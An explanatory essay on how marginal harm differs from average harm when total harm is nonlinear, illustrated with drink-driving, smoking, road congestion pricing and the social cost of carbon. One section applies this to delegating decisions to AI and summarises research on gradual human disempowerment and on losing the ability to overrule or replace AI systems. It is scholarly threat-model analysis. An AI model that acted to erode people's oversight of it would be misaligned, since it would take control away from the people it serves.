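# Marginal versus average damage when total harm is nonlinear, from carbon emissions to decisions delegated to AI

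## Marginal, average and total harm

Marginal harm is the extra harm done by one more unit of an activity. Average harm is the total harm so far divided by the number of units. The two are equal when total harm is proportional to the activity, but otherwise they can differ by a large factor. Economists use the distinction to study factory costs, fisheries, traffic and pollution. It also applies to delegating decisions to AI systems. If AI already makes many of a society's decisions, delegating one more may not do the same harm as delegating the earlier ones did.

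A delegated decision is one that a person or an institution leaves to an AI system, such as whether to approve a loan or how to order a hospital waiting list. The AI share is the fraction of decisions, in one domain or in society as a whole, that people have delegated. Anyone considering the next delegation will naturally look at average harm, which is the total harm so far divided by the number of delegated decisions. Marginal harm is the harm the next decision will add, and we can read it directly from the record only if every decision has added the same amount. Macmillan's *Two Key Concepts*, a textbook module on the costs of production, calls confusing marginal with average "a major source of error in economics".

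### The terms, with everyday examples

D(x) is the total harm done by a quantity x of the activity. Marginal harm is D′(x), the slope of total harm at that quantity, and average harm is D(x)/x.

Drink-driving shows how much marginal harm can differ from average harm. *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk*, a case-control study of drivers, found that, after adjusting for age and gender, drivers with 0.05 grams of alcohol per 210 litres of breath had 2.07 times the crash risk of drivers with no alcohol, and drivers at 0.08 had 3.93 times the risk. *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk Study*, a summary of the findings by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, gives a figure of 12 times at 0.15. If harm is measured as the excess over a sober driver's risk, each hundredth of a gram up to 0.05 adds about 0.2 of a sober driver's risk, each from 0.05 to 0.08 adds about 0.6, and each from 0.08 to 0.15 adds more than 1.1.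 Harm of this kind is convex, meaning that its slope rises with quantity, so each unit adds more than the one before.

Concave harm has a slope that falls, so each unit adds less than the one before. Smoking and heart disease come close to it. Hackshaw, Morris and colleagues (2018), in *Low cigarette consumption and risk of coronary heart disease and stroke*, pooled 141 cohort studies and estimated the risk for men who smoke one cigarette a day at 1.48 times that of men who have never smoked. For 20 a day it was 2.04 times. The first cigarette therefore adds 0.48 and the other nineteen together add 0.56, or about 0.03 each. A smoker who cuts down from 20 to one, expecting to shed 95% of the extra risk, sheds roughly half of it. (The steep start followed by a much flatter stretch is the solid part of this finding. The log-linear model that Hackshaw and colleagues fitted cannot say much about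 how the curve bends between one cigarette and 20.)

The risk of lung cancer from smoking follows a different curve. Hackshaw and colleagues cite a large American study in which it rose roughly in a straight line with the number of cigarettes smoked. Whether the harm of smoking is concave therefore depends on which harm is meant. The same may well be true of delegated decisions, since wrong answers, lost skills and lost bargaining power need not grow at the same rate.

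The baseline is the quantity that has happened, or that people expect to happen, apart from the unit in question. A driver whose blood alcohol level goes from zero to 0.05 adds 1.07 to the risk. Going from 0.05 to 0.08 is a smaller step but adds 1.86, because of the alcohol the driver has already drunk. When harm takes years to unfold, the baseline also includes later units, so estimates of the social cost of carbon (the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide) need a forecast of everyone else's emissions.

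External cost is the part of an act's cost that falls on people other than the one who chooses it. A drunk driver risks his own life, but the risk to others on the road is an external cost. The textbook chapter *Externalities and the Environment* uses the example of a steelmaker that pays for ore, coke and labour but not for its smoke. The firm compares the price of steel with its own costs alone, and so makes too much steel. The external cost per tonne need not rise with output. If every tonne did the same damage to the neighbours, that damage would still be wholly external, but the harm curve would be a straight line. Economists who propose a charge on such damage generally set it at the marginal harm, which equals the average harm when the curve is a straight line.

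### When marginal harm exceeds average harm

Marginal harm is above average harm exactly when the average is rising. Most people know the rule from school marks: a grade above a student's current average pulls the average up, and one below it drags the average down. The proof takes one line of calculus, which Osborne (1997), in *The relation between marginals and averages*, sets out for any total. Write A(x) = D(x)/x for average harm and differentiate:

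A′(x) = D′(x)/x − D(x)/x² = [D′(x) − A(x)]/x

Since x is positive, A′(x) has the same sign as the gap between marginal and average. Turned round, the formula reads

D′(x) = A(x) + x·A′(x)

and in this form it has a useful meaning. One more unit brings its own average share of the harm, A(x), and it also shifts the average for all the x units already there.

A fishery illustrates the second term, with a benefit in place of a harm. *Externalities and the Environment* describes a lake where adding boats increases the total catch but reduces the catch per boat. Suppose ten boats catch 100 fish each, and adding an eleventh reduces every boat's catch to 95. The total rises by only 45, from 1,000 to 1,045, because the other ten boats each catch five fewer. But the new boat's owner counts all 95 of its fish as the return on the boat. People decide whether to buy a boat based on this average catch,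 so they buy too many.

How large can the gap between marginal and average be? The simplest family of curves gives a clean answer. Let total harm be a power of quantity, D(x) = kxⁿ, where k sets the scale and n the bend. Then

marginal harm = D′(x) = nkxⁿ⁻¹

average harm = D(x)/x = kxⁿ⁻¹

and dividing one by the other leaves n. This marginal-to-average ratio is what economists call the elasticity of total harm: a one percent rise in quantity raises total harm by about n percent. With n = 3, for instance, 1.01³ is 1.0303, a rise of 3%. The table sets k = 1 and works out four cases at a quantity of 4 and again at 16.

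| n | Total at x = 4 | Average | Marginal | Total at x = 16 | Average | Marginal | Marginal ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 256 | 16 | 32 | 2 |
| 3 | 64 | 16 | 48 | 4,096 | 256 | 768 | 3 |

Between the two quantities, marginal harm grows sixteenfold when n = 3 and halves when n = 0.5, but the ratio of marginal to average harm stays the same for each n. At any quantity, using average harm to estimate the harm from the next unit would give a figure too low by a factor of three when n = 3 and too high by a factor of two when n = 0.5.

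The scale k has also dropped out, so estimating n requires only proportional changes in harm and in quantity, not a value in money. This helps with subjects like delegation, where nobody has a good way to put a price on the harm. The estimate still requires a consistent measure of total harm, which is hard to construct.

The table's marginal figures are slopes, which only roughly approximate the harm from the next whole unit when quantities are small. With n = 2, going from 4 to 5 adds 9 rather than 8. The difference is negligible for a society that makes millions of decisions a day, provided the curve is smooth and has no threshold where total harm jumps. The table also uses pure powers, which few real curves follow. Suppose each unit does a fixed harm a and also makes things slightly worse for the rest, so that D(x) = ax + bx², with a and b positive. The marginal-to-average ratio is then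 (a + 2bx)/(a + bx), which is close to 1 when the activity is rare and rises towards 2 as it becomes common. A ratio measured accurately early in the spread of a technology could therefore be too low twenty years later.

### Above average is not the same as rising

"The next unit does more harm than the average one" and "each unit does more harm than the last" are different claims, though they sound alike. The first compares the slope of the harm curve with the average harm per unit so far, and the second concerns whether that slope is rising, so either can be true while the other is false.

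In Macmillan's example of a salsa maker, marginal cost rises while it is still below average cost. The firm pays $108 a day to rent equipment before it makes any salsa. The second case adds $36 to its costs and the third adds $60, but the average cost per case falls from $78 to $72 because the rent is spread over more cases. Marginal cost exceeds the average only at the fourth case, which adds $84 and raises the average to $75. If the first delegated decision caused a fixed harm, regardless of how many decisions followed, that harm would act like the rent. It would keep the average high for a long time, so later decisions would seem less harmful by comparison even as each did more damage than the one before.

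The opposite combination, falling marginal harm and rising average harm, needs a total-harm curve that steepens and then begins to level off. If five units do 1, 2, 9, 8 and 7 points of harm in turn, marginal harm falls after the third unit, but average harm rises from 4 after three units to 5 after four and 5.4 after five. The average keeps rising because the fourth and fifth units, though less harmful than the third, each do more harm than the average of the units before them. A drop in harm from one unit to the next therefore doesn't show that the average is falling.

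Rising marginal harm does guarantee that marginal harm is above the average in the common case where harm is zero at zero quantity, with nothing like the salsa maker's rent, and the slope has risen the whole way. The average is then the mean of all the slopes so far, which is lower than the present slope because every earlier slope was lower. Many people assume this case without saying so when they discuss convex harm, which is probably why they confuse rising marginal harm with marginal harm that is above the average.

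The two claims also need different evidence. To show that marginal harm is above average, a researcher needs the slope today and the total harm since the beginning. To show that marginal harm is rising, the researcher needs only the slope at two different quantities. For AI the second is likely to be easier, since nobody has recorded the harm from the first automated decisions onward. Neither finding settles whether the next delegation is worth making, because its benefit can justify harm several times the average.

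### Why delegated decisions might add up

Individually sensible decisions to delegate may still be harmful in total, even though each decision, unlike a unit of emissions, has its own consequences. The best-known argument for this is gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues put forward in January 2025 and later published at a machine learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's labour and judgement. A firm that replaces its analysts with a cheaper and better AI system has a good reason to do so, as does a ministry that automates its casework or a reader who prefers AI-written stories. But each such step slightly reduces how much the larger system needs people, and so reduces its incentive to respond to them.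 This loss is an externality in the strict sense, because the firm keeps the savings while everyone shares the loss of influence.

The domains also affect one another. Kulveit and colleagues point out that economic power shapes political decisions and the stories a culture tells, and that cultural change affects how people vote and spend. People who had lost economic power would therefore be less able to defend themselves through politics. They fear an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which could happen without any AI system seizing power or any single decision looking like a mistake. On their account, making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, because the harm comes from the systems' combined effect.

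If the argument is right, the total harm from delegated decisions could be very large, but the argument alone doesn't establish whether each delegation does more harm than the last. The same total could come from a million equal losses of influence or from a million losses that start tiny and grow. Harm could also be concave, because once people have lost most of their say in a domain, automating another decision there takes away little more. Smaller models also get the shape of their harm curve from an assumption. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, harm is linear if errors stay where they occur and convex if they spread.

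Feedback between domains, even if all of it is reinforcing, does not necessarily make total harm convex in the number of decisions delegated to AI. It can make delegation spread faster without making any one delegation more harmful. Total harm would then accelerate from year to year but rise in a straight line with the number of decisions, and the slope of that line is the harm from one more decision. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this and similar scenarios for a different reason, that all their feedback reinforces the decline and none of it comes from people who notice what is happening, organise and push back. That criticism seems fair, and such opposition could well flatten the curve or send the AI share back down.

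A high AI share of decisions is also not the same as disempowerment. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three steps: the transfer of authority, the erosion of human agency, and the loss of any realistic way to restore that agency. Each step needs its own evidence. A society may delegate many decisions and stay in charge if it can still overrule and replace its AI systems. In that case, much of the harm depends on how well the society keeps those abilities, and only loosely on how many decisions it delegates.

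Total harm may initially fall as people delegate more decisions to AI. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) lists ways AI advice can leave people better off, including by giving them access to expertise they could not otherwise afford and by improving poor decisions. A delegated decision that replaces a careless human one has negative net harm, which lowers the total.

Decisions also differ from tonnes of carbon dioxide because they are not interchangeable. Suppose people delegate trivial decisions to AI first, such as sorting email, and serious ones last, such as sentencing. Marginal harm would then rise with the AI share because the later decisions matter more, even if no delegation made any other more harmful. That rise would not show how much harm comes from delegating one more trivial decision at a high AI share. Measuring that requires holding the decision fixed and changing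 only how many others people have already delegated.

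## Road congestion, where each driver delays all the others

Road traffic is the simplest case in which researchers have measured the gap between marginal and average harm, because the harm is lost time and each car causes it in much the same way.

Suppose x cars use a road and each trip takes t(x) minutes, so the drivers together spend x·t(x) minutes. The rule from the previous section then gives the time that one more car adds:

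marginal cost = t(x) + x·t′(x)

The first term, the average cost, is the time the new driver's own trip takes, which is all the driver considers when deciding whether to drive. The second, x·t′(x), is an external cost, the delay one driver imposes on everyone else.

Economists have known about this second term for a century. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou imagined two roads between the same places. Drivers would divide between them until both trips were equally troublesome. Moving a few carts off the road that crowded more easily could then save the remaining carts a lot of trouble while adding only a little on the other road, but no driver had a reason to move. In 1961, Alan Walters set out the average and marginal cost curves for highways and tried to estimate the gap between them. William Vickrey wanted to charge drivers for that gap. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026),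 in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, credit him with first proposing a charge for Manhattan, in the 1950s.

### The textbook curve

The size of the imposed delay depends on how steeply travel time rises with traffic. The standard formula comes from the US Bureau of Public Roads, which published it in 1964:

t = t₀[1 + 0.15(v/c)⁴]

Here t₀ is the travel time on an empty road, v is the traffic in cars per hour and c is the road's capacity. Each driver's delay is the travel time above t₀, or 0.15t₀(v/c)⁴. Multiplying by v gives total delay, which grows as the fifth power of traffic, so marginal delay is five times average delay. The new driver bears one fifth of the marginal delay, and everyone else bears the other four fifths.

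At capacity (v/c = 1), the average delay is 0.15t₀, the delay imposed on others is 0.60t₀, and the marginal delay is 0.75t₀. At half capacity, (v/c)⁴ is 1/16, so all three delays are one-sixteenth as large. The table shows the results for a trip that takes 20 minutes on an empty road, including a case where traffic is 20% above capacity. In the formula, v can exceed capacity because planners use it for the number of drivers who want to use the road.

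| Traffic ÷ capacity | Own delay | Delay imposed on others | Marginal delay | Marginal ÷ average, delay only | Marginal ÷ average, whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 s | 45 s | 56 s | 5 | 1.04 |
| 1.0 | 3 min | 12 min | 15 min | 5 | 1.52 |
| 1.2 | 6 min 13 s | 24 min 53 s | 31 min 6 s | 5 | 1.95 |

The same driver in the same car therefore delays other people by a total of 45 seconds or 12 minutes, depending on how many are already on the road. The ratio of marginal to average delay is 5 at every traffic level, so it doesn't distinguish these cases. The same ratio for total travel time rises with traffic, because the 20 minutes that everyone would spend on an empty road make up a smaller share of the trip as delay grows.

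The 12 minutes of delay is shared among the other drivers. If capacity is 2,000 cars an hour, each loses about a third of a second, which nobody would notice.

### Why no driver is the last one

Every driver on the road has the same marginal effect, 15 minutes, because in the formula all the cars share the road at once. If any one of the 2,000 drivers had stayed at home, each of the others would have saved the same third of a second. The drivers who arrived last are therefore no more responsible for the traffic jam than those who set out early and found the road clear.

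These effects add up to 30,000 minutes (2,000 drivers at 15 minutes each), but the total delay is only 6,000 minutes (2,000 drivers at 3 minutes each). The sums differ because each 15-minute figure assumes that all the other drivers are still on the road. If everyone stayed at home, the total delay would fall by 6,000 minutes. The 3-minute average is the right figure for dividing the total into equal shares, but it doesn't measure how much one driver's decision changes the total.

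When cars wait in line, earlier arrivals delay the others more than later ones do, the opposite of what blaming the last to arrive would suggest. Vickrey's 1969 model has a bottleneck that lets through a fixed number of cars per hour. Suppose a bridge lets one car through every two seconds and the morning queue lasts an hour. An extra car at the start hardly waits, but it makes each of the 1,800 cars behind it wait two seconds longer, an hour in total. An extra car that crosses five minutes before the queue clears adds only five minutes to the others' total wait.

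Delegated decisions in force at the same time may be more like cars sharing a road than cars in a queue. If their harm depends on how many there are at once, withdrawing an old delegation would reduce it as much as withdrawing the newest, provided that the two are alike and people can still reverse both. (Harm that accumulates over the years, as climate damage does, needs separate treatment.)

### A straight line in Bangalore

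The formula's fourth power is an assumption about a typical road. In *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing*, Kreindler (2024) measured how delay rises across all of Bangalore, where weekday traffic averaged about 10 miles per hour.

Half of the study was an experiment on drivers' preferences. Kreindler enrolled 497 drivers recruited at petrol stations. A phone app tracked their trips, and the study deducted charges from a prepaid account. One charge was a rate per kilometre that peaked at 12 or 24 rupees during rush hour. The other was a flat fee of 80 or 160 rupees for crossing a small area on the driver's usual route, which the driver could avoid by taking a detour 3 to 14 minutes longer. Under the rush-hour charge, people who travelled before the morning peak left three or four minutes earlier. The flat fee raised use of the detour by 27 percentage points. From these responses, Kreindler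 estimated that drivers would pay 595 rupees to avoid an hour of driving and nearly as much, 534 rupees, to avoid arriving an hour early.

The other half of the study measured how traffic density affects travel time. Kreindler calculated density, the number of trips under way at a given moment, from about 140,000 trips recorded by the app, and took the time per kilometre on 30 routes from Google Maps. Simply comparing the two could mislead, because an accident both slows cars and raises density. Kreindler therefore used the predictable changes in density over the day as people go to work and come home.

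Travel time per kilometre rose linearly with traffic density, even at the busiest hours, by about 0.1 minutes for each increase of 10% of average density. When Kreindler estimated the exponent on density instead of assuming it, the 95% confidence interval excluded even an exponent of 1.06. The relationship was also linear on individual main roads and on Sundays, so averaging over the city is less likely to have hidden a curve.

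Total harm is nonlinear here even though time per car rises in a straight line, because total time then contains a squared term, like the curve ax + bx² in the previous section. Marginal delay is therefore twice average delay, as long as quantity is measured as density. The baseline also matters in Bangalore, where Kreindler calculated that an extra 7 km trip adds 1.3 minutes to other people's driving if it starts at 7 am and 14.6 minutes if it starts at 9 am, when the trip itself takes 26 minutes.

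Nor does the line refute the American formula outright, because the two use different quantities. The formula uses flow, the number of cars per hour, and Kreindler used density. When traffic slows, each car stays on the road for longer, so density rises faster than flow. In steady traffic, density is flow q multiplied by time per kilometre t. If t = a + b·density, then t = a + bqt, which gives

t = a/(1 − bq)

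and this curve bends upwards as flow increases. The same road can thus have a straight line in one quantity and a steep curve in the other, and anyone who calls a harm convex should say in which quantity.

The benefit of a peak charge depended heavily on how delay rose with traffic density. Kreindler simulated the optimal charge for each departure time. The average trip fell from 37.5 minutes to 35.0, but less convenient schedules cancelled about two thirds of the benefit. The net gain to commuters was 2.3%, with a confidence interval from 0.3% to 9.1%. When Kreindler made delay rise with density to the power of 1.5, the gain was 11.6%, and with a power of 0.5 it was 0.1%.

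The gain was small even though a 9 am trip adds 14.6 minutes to other people's travel time. A peak charge helps by moving trips from times when they do more harm to times when they do less. Bangalore's commuters would move by only a few minutes, and with a linear relationship, a trip at 8:50 does almost as much harm as one at 9:00. Marginal harm can therefore be large even when rescheduling trips brings little benefit.

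The estimates of drivers' preferences are less reliable than the estimate of the road curve. Only about 6% of eligible drivers took part in the experiment, and around half of the treated drivers surveyed by phone could not remember features of their charges. The simulations also leave out pollution and bus passengers' time. Kreindler expects the line to bend upwards at some heavier level of traffic, when cars start to block junctions, but found that Bangalore does not usually reach that level. This is surprising because Bangalore was then India's most congested city, and the textbook formula could not have shown it. There is far less evidence about the shape of the curve for delegated decisions than for traffic.

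### Steeper roads in New York

New York has charged most cars $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times since 5 January 2025. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) estimates that 11% fewer vehicles entered the area from January to October than would have without the toll. That count includes vehicles on two untolled highways along the edges. The distance driven in the zone fell by 7.1%. Compared with a year earlier, average speeds were 4.6% higher in the area as a whole and 23% higher in the morning on the bridges and tunnels leading to it.

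Cook and colleagues estimated a larger effect on speed, using Google Maps data. They compared the zone with a weighted combination of other large American cities to estimate what New York's speeds would have been without the toll. They estimated that the toll raised speeds by 11% overall, with an increase of 15% in the first four months and 10% after that. They suggest that some drivers returned after learning that the roads were faster.

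These figures allow a rough estimate of the delay each driver in Manhattan imposes on others. A 4.6% rise in speed means about 4.4% less time per mile. If a 7.1% cut in driving produced it, a 1% cut in driving saves about 0.6% of everyone's time, so each minute a driver spends on the road adds about 0.6 minutes to other people's trips. With the 11% rise in speed, it adds about 1.4 minutes. Both calculations assume that only the toll changed the amount of driving, which is unlikely to be exactly true. For comparison, Kreindler cites estimates of 0.66 minutes for Rome and about 1.6 for highways in Beijing, and the Bangalore trip at 9 am comes to 0.56. The American formula gives 0.52 at capacity and reaches 1.4 only when traffic is nearly 40% above capacity.

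Roads within a city also differ greatly, which a single citywide figure doesn't show. In *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), an earlier version of their study, Cook and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each of six bridges and tunnels into the zone. They assumed that speed stays constant up to a critical density, after which time per mile rises as a power of the excess density. Density at 3 pm fell by similar amounts in the Holland Tunnel and on the Queensboro Bridge, but speed rose by 5 miles per hour more on the bridge, which had been on a steeper part of its curve. Speed on the Manhattan Bridge did not change. Cook and colleagues inferred density from the number of phones passing, so the exact curves are somewhat uncertain.

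The ranking of the crossings also depends on the hour. 6sqft's *One year of congestion pricing in NYC, 27 million fewer vehicles* reports that in the first year, morning rush-hour speeds rose 51% in the Holland Tunnel and 29.3% on the Queensboro Bridge, while in the afternoon the bridge had the larger increase. A planner estimating the marginal harm of a car in the tunnel would therefore need to know the time of its trip.

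Most of the benefit went to drivers who did not pay the toll. Cars bound for Manhattan use many other roads on the way, and Cook and colleagues found that speeds rose on those roads too, by 6.4% where at least four fifths of drivers had been travelling to or from the zone. In their draft slides, *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, they estimate that drivers save 12,780 hours a day on 274,000 tolled car trips and 89,930 hours on 27.3 million untolled ones. That is nearly three minutes per tolled trip and about 12 seconds per untolled trip. An evaluation that ignored 12-second savings would have missed almost nine tenths of the time saved. Harm spread in such small amounts, like the third of a second on the textbook road, is easy to underestimate.

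It is hard to choose the right quantity, because the number of entries is a poor guide to the number of cars on the streets at any moment. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an independent analysis of public traffic data, found that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4% lower than a year earlier. Yet the city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds fell to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest in its open records. Private cars, pickups and vans made 7% fewer entries, but taxis and other hired cars, which may drive around the zone for hours after entering, made 2% more.

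The curve can also move. Traffic will be slower at the same density if a city turns car lanes into bus or bicycle lanes, or if more cars stop to pick up passengers. SparkyData notes that the number of vehicles entering the core of Manhattan has fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, although taxis slowed during the 2010s. A researcher who fitted a single curve to those years would wrongly conclude that removing cars slows traffic.

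## Climate damage and the cost of one more tonne

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries and causes a small loss in each year that the warming lasts. The social cost of carbon is the present value of all those losses for one extra tonne emitted in a given year. Published estimates range from about $2 to more than $1,000 per tonne, partly because researchers disagree about how the harm from an extra tonne changes as emissions accumulate.

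### Running the model twice

Economists compute the figure by running a model of the climate and the economy twice. *Damage functions and the social cost of carbon* (Russell, van Kooten and colleagues, 2022) starts with a baseline forecast of the world's emissions. A climate model turns the forecast into a path of future temperatures. A damage function then gives the share of world output lost at each temperature, and multiplying that share by forecast output gives each year's damage in dollars.

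The second run is identical except for one extra tonne of carbon dioxide in a single year, say 2020. Every later year is then very slightly warmer and slightly more costly. The social cost of carbon for 2020 is the difference between the two runs, discounted and added up:

SCC = Σ (D₁,ₜ − D₀,ₜ)/(1 + r)ᵗ

Here D₀,ₜ is the damage t years after 2020 on the baseline, D₁,ₜ is the damage with the extra tonne, and r is the discount rate. To find the figure for 2050, the modeller adds the tonne in 2050 instead.

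The discount rate matters a great deal because much of the damage comes late. At the 2.5% rate that Russell and colleagues use, a dollar of damage a century from now counts as 8 cents today, compared with 14 cents at 2% and 5 cents at 3%.

### From emissions to lost income

Emissions raise the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, the higher concentration traps more heat, the heat raises the temperature, and the higher temperature reduces income. Whether the next tonne costs more than the last depends on how each of these effects grows as its cause increases.

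Oceans and plants absorb part of what people emit. Russell and colleagues, like many modellers, assume that a fixed fraction of the carbon in the air moves into the ocean each year. Under this assumption, concentration rises linearly with emissions, because an extra tonne adds the same amount whatever the starting concentration.

The next link is concave, because trapped heat rises with the logarithm of concentration:

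F = 3.71 × ln(M/M₀)/ln 2

Each doubling of the carbon in the air, starting from the amount before industrialisation, traps an extra 3.71 watts of heat per square metre. The second doubling takes twice as much carbon as the first, so a tonne added at double the concentration traps only half as much extra heat as a tonne added at the original concentration.

Temperature rises roughly in proportion to trapped heat, after a delay while the oceans warm. In their main runs, Russell and colleagues assume 3.1°C of eventual warming for each doubling of the carbon dioxide concentration.

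The function linking warming to economic damage is usually convex. In DICE, the best-known model of climate and the economy, the economist William Nordhaus assumes that warming of T degrees removes a share of output close to 0.00236T². That is about 2% at 3°C and 8.5% at 6°C. The slope is proportional to T, so an extra tenth of a degree removes about twice as large a share of output at 4°C as at 2°C.

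To combine the links, multiply their slopes. Let m be the concentration as a multiple of its pre-industrial level. The slope of the heat curve is proportional to 1/m and the slope of the damage curve is proportional to T, which is itself proportional to ln(m). The harm from one more tonne in the air, as a share of output, is therefore proportional to

ln(m)/m

which rises until m reaches 2.72 and then falls. The table works this out for long-run warming, using Nordhaus's coefficient.

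| Concentration ÷ pre-industrial | Long-run warming | Damage, % of output | Harm from one more tonne in the air (1 at a doubling) | Marginal ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.8°C | 0.8 | 0.78 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 3.1°C | 2.3 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| 2.72 | 4.5°C | 4.7 | 1.06 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 6.2°C | 9.1 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Total damage is four times as large at quadruple the pre-industrial concentration as at double, yet one more tonne does the same harm at both. Over that range, damage rises almost linearly with concentration, because warming is strongly concave in concentration and damage is strongly convex in warming. At 1.5 times the pre-industrial level, about where the world is now, marginal harm is still rising. It exceeds average harm in every row of the table, even the last, where it has begun to fall.

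### Do the bends cancel?

Golosov, Hassler and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Taxes on Fossil Fuel in General Equilibrium*, assume that the curvature in how carbon affects temperature exactly cancels the curvature in how temperature affects damage. Their damage function therefore relates carbon directly to lost output. The share of output that survives is exp[−γ(S − S₀)], where S is the carbon in the air, S₀ is the pre-industrial amount and γ sets the strength of the damage. Each extra tonne in the air removes the same fraction of the remaining output.

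In the resulting formula, the cost of one more tonne as a share of GDP depends only on the discount rate, the expected value of γ and how quickly carbon leaves the air. The formula doesn't require the stock of carbon or forecasts of emissions, technology or population.

The formula needs three further assumptions: the amount of carbon in the air is a linear function of past emissions, people save a constant share of income, and their wellbeing rises with the logarithm of their consumption. The last assumption removes economic growth from the formula, because a world twice as rich loses twice as many dollars to the same warming, but each dollar matters half as much to the people who lose it. Golosov and colleagues argue from numerical tests that the formula remains roughly right when they relax these assumptions.

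The estimate still depends on the choice of discount rate and on how severe the damage will be, which is uncertain. At a discount rate of 1.5%, the paper's central figure is $57 per ton of carbon, or about $16 per ton of carbon dioxide (a ton of carbon makes 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide). At 0.1%, it is $500 per ton of carbon. If damage turned out to be what Nordhaus called catastrophic, the figure at 1.5% would be $489 per ton of carbon, compared with about $25 for moderate damage.

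Dietz and Venmans (2018), in *Cumulative carbon emissions and economic policy*, object to the assumption about carbon in the air. As the ocean absorbs carbon dioxide, it becomes more acidic and absorbs further carbon dioxide more slowly, so more of each new tonne stays in the air. Concentration is therefore a convex function of emissions. In Earth system models, this convexity almost exactly offsets the logarithmic relation between concentration and trapped heat, so warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, at about 0.00048°C per billion tonnes.

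Nothing is then left to offset the bend in the damage curve. The two accounts differ in only one link:

| Link | Golosov and colleagues | Dietz and Venmans |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions to carbon in the air | Straight | Convex |
| Carbon in the air to warming | Concave | Concave |
| Warming to damage | Convex | Convex |
| Whole chain, as a share of output | Straight | Convex |

Dietz and Venmans use a damage function close to Nordhaus's, with output losses of 2% at 2°C of warming and 8% at 4°C. If the world produces $100 trillion a year, their central values imply that an extra tonne of carbon dioxide does 48 cents of damage a year at 1°C of warming above pre-industrial levels and 96 cents a year at 2°C.

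Their estimate of the cost per tonne starts at $44 and reaches $185 after 50 years and $729 after 100. Most of that increase comes from economic growth, because the same warming does more damage in a larger economy. Output in their model grows about twelvefold over the century and the cost per tonne nearly seventeenfold, so the cost rises by only about 40% as a share of output. That rise is modest partly because the calculation follows the path they consider optimal, on which warming reaches only 1.7°C after a century.

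The physical evidence favours Dietz and Venmans. In almost all Earth system models, warming rises in a straight line with cumulative emissions, and the historical record, though noisier, is consistent with this. But the relationship applies only to carbon dioxide, not to other greenhouse gases, and in most models the line starts to flatten slightly beyond about 7,700 billion tonnes. Dietz and Venmans also note that nobody has an obvious physical explanation for why the two bends offset each other so well.

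The shape of the whole curve also depends on the damage function, which is the part of the chain that researchers know least about, so better physics doesn't settle it. Dietz and Venmans show that if damage rose in a straight line with warming, their model would give the same result as Golosov and colleagues' model, with a cost per tonne that grows only as fast as the economy.

### The same tonne on two emission paths

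Russell and colleagues ran four damage functions through one climate model, which makes the function's effect easy to see. The table shows their results for a tonne emitted in 2020, on the lowest and highest of four standard emission paths. All figures are in 2005 dollars and use a 2.5% discount rate and the same high-growth scenario.

| Damage function | Lowest emissions | Highest emissions | Highest ÷ lowest |
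|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | $83 | $104 | 1.26 |
| Weitzman | $96 | $576 | 5.98 |
| Golosov | $195 | $199 | 1.02 |
| Burke | $1,994 | $776 | 0.39 |

The Golosov figure is constant by assumption. Nordhaus's rises by a quarter and then levels off, so it is almost the same on the two highest paths. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the harm from one more tonne hardly changes once the concentration has doubled. But the climate model here doesn't include ocean saturation, and if Dietz and Venmans are right about that, Nordhaus's damage function should produce a larger increase.

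The economist Martin Weitzman thought Nordhaus's curve understated the harm from extreme warming. His function follows it closely at first, then rises sharply, with losses reaching 50% of output at 6°C and 99% at 12°C. An extra tonne therefore does much more damage on a path that leads to high temperatures. But the curve must eventually flatten, because losses can't exceed total output. When Russell and colleagues assumed a more sensitive climate, with 5.3°C of warming per doubling of CO2, the cost of an extra tonne under Weitzman's function rose from $462 on the lowest path to $2,000 on the second highest, then fell to $1,493 on the highest.

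With the fourth function, an extra tonne does less damage as the world warms. Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel estimated how temperature affected economic growth in 166 countries from 1960 to 2010. Lost growth compounds, so by late in the century a warm world is much poorer than it would have been without the warming, and an extra tonne has less income left to reduce.

Russell and colleagues' coefficients give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Starting from a recent average world temperature of 14°C, warming of 2°C by 2100 would leave about 66% of the income the world would otherwise have had, and 4°C would leave about 31%. An extra tenth of a degree would remove another 2.0% of that potential income in the first case and 1.5% in the second. Going from 2°C to 4°C therefore doubles the total loss but reduces the marginal loss by a quarter. The cost of one more tonne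 can be low because earlier tonnes have already done so much damage.

There are good reasons to doubt the Burke figures. Agarwala and Tol (2026), in *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon*, call the underlying model misspecified and say that it overstates damage in hot countries. Russell and colleagues also think the function looks too high, given how mild the damage has been so far. The mechanism doesn't depend on those numbers, though, because any harm that shrinks what is left to damage can work this way.

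The cost of one more tonne can rise over time even if it doesn't rise with emissions. Under the Golosov function, a tonne emitted in 2050 costs between $380 and $393 on all four paths, about twice the figure for 2020. The carbon stock has no effect on the cost as a share of output in that function, so the doubling comes from economic growth. People who see official carbon costs rise each decade could easily mistake the effect of economic growth for evidence of convex damage.

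### Why today's figure depends on later emissions

Every tonne in the table is emitted in 2020, after nearly the same history of emissions. The sixfold difference in the Weitzman row therefore comes almost entirely from what other people emit afterwards. An extra tonne emitted today will still be warming the planet in 2080, and the damage it does then will depend on how warm the world is.

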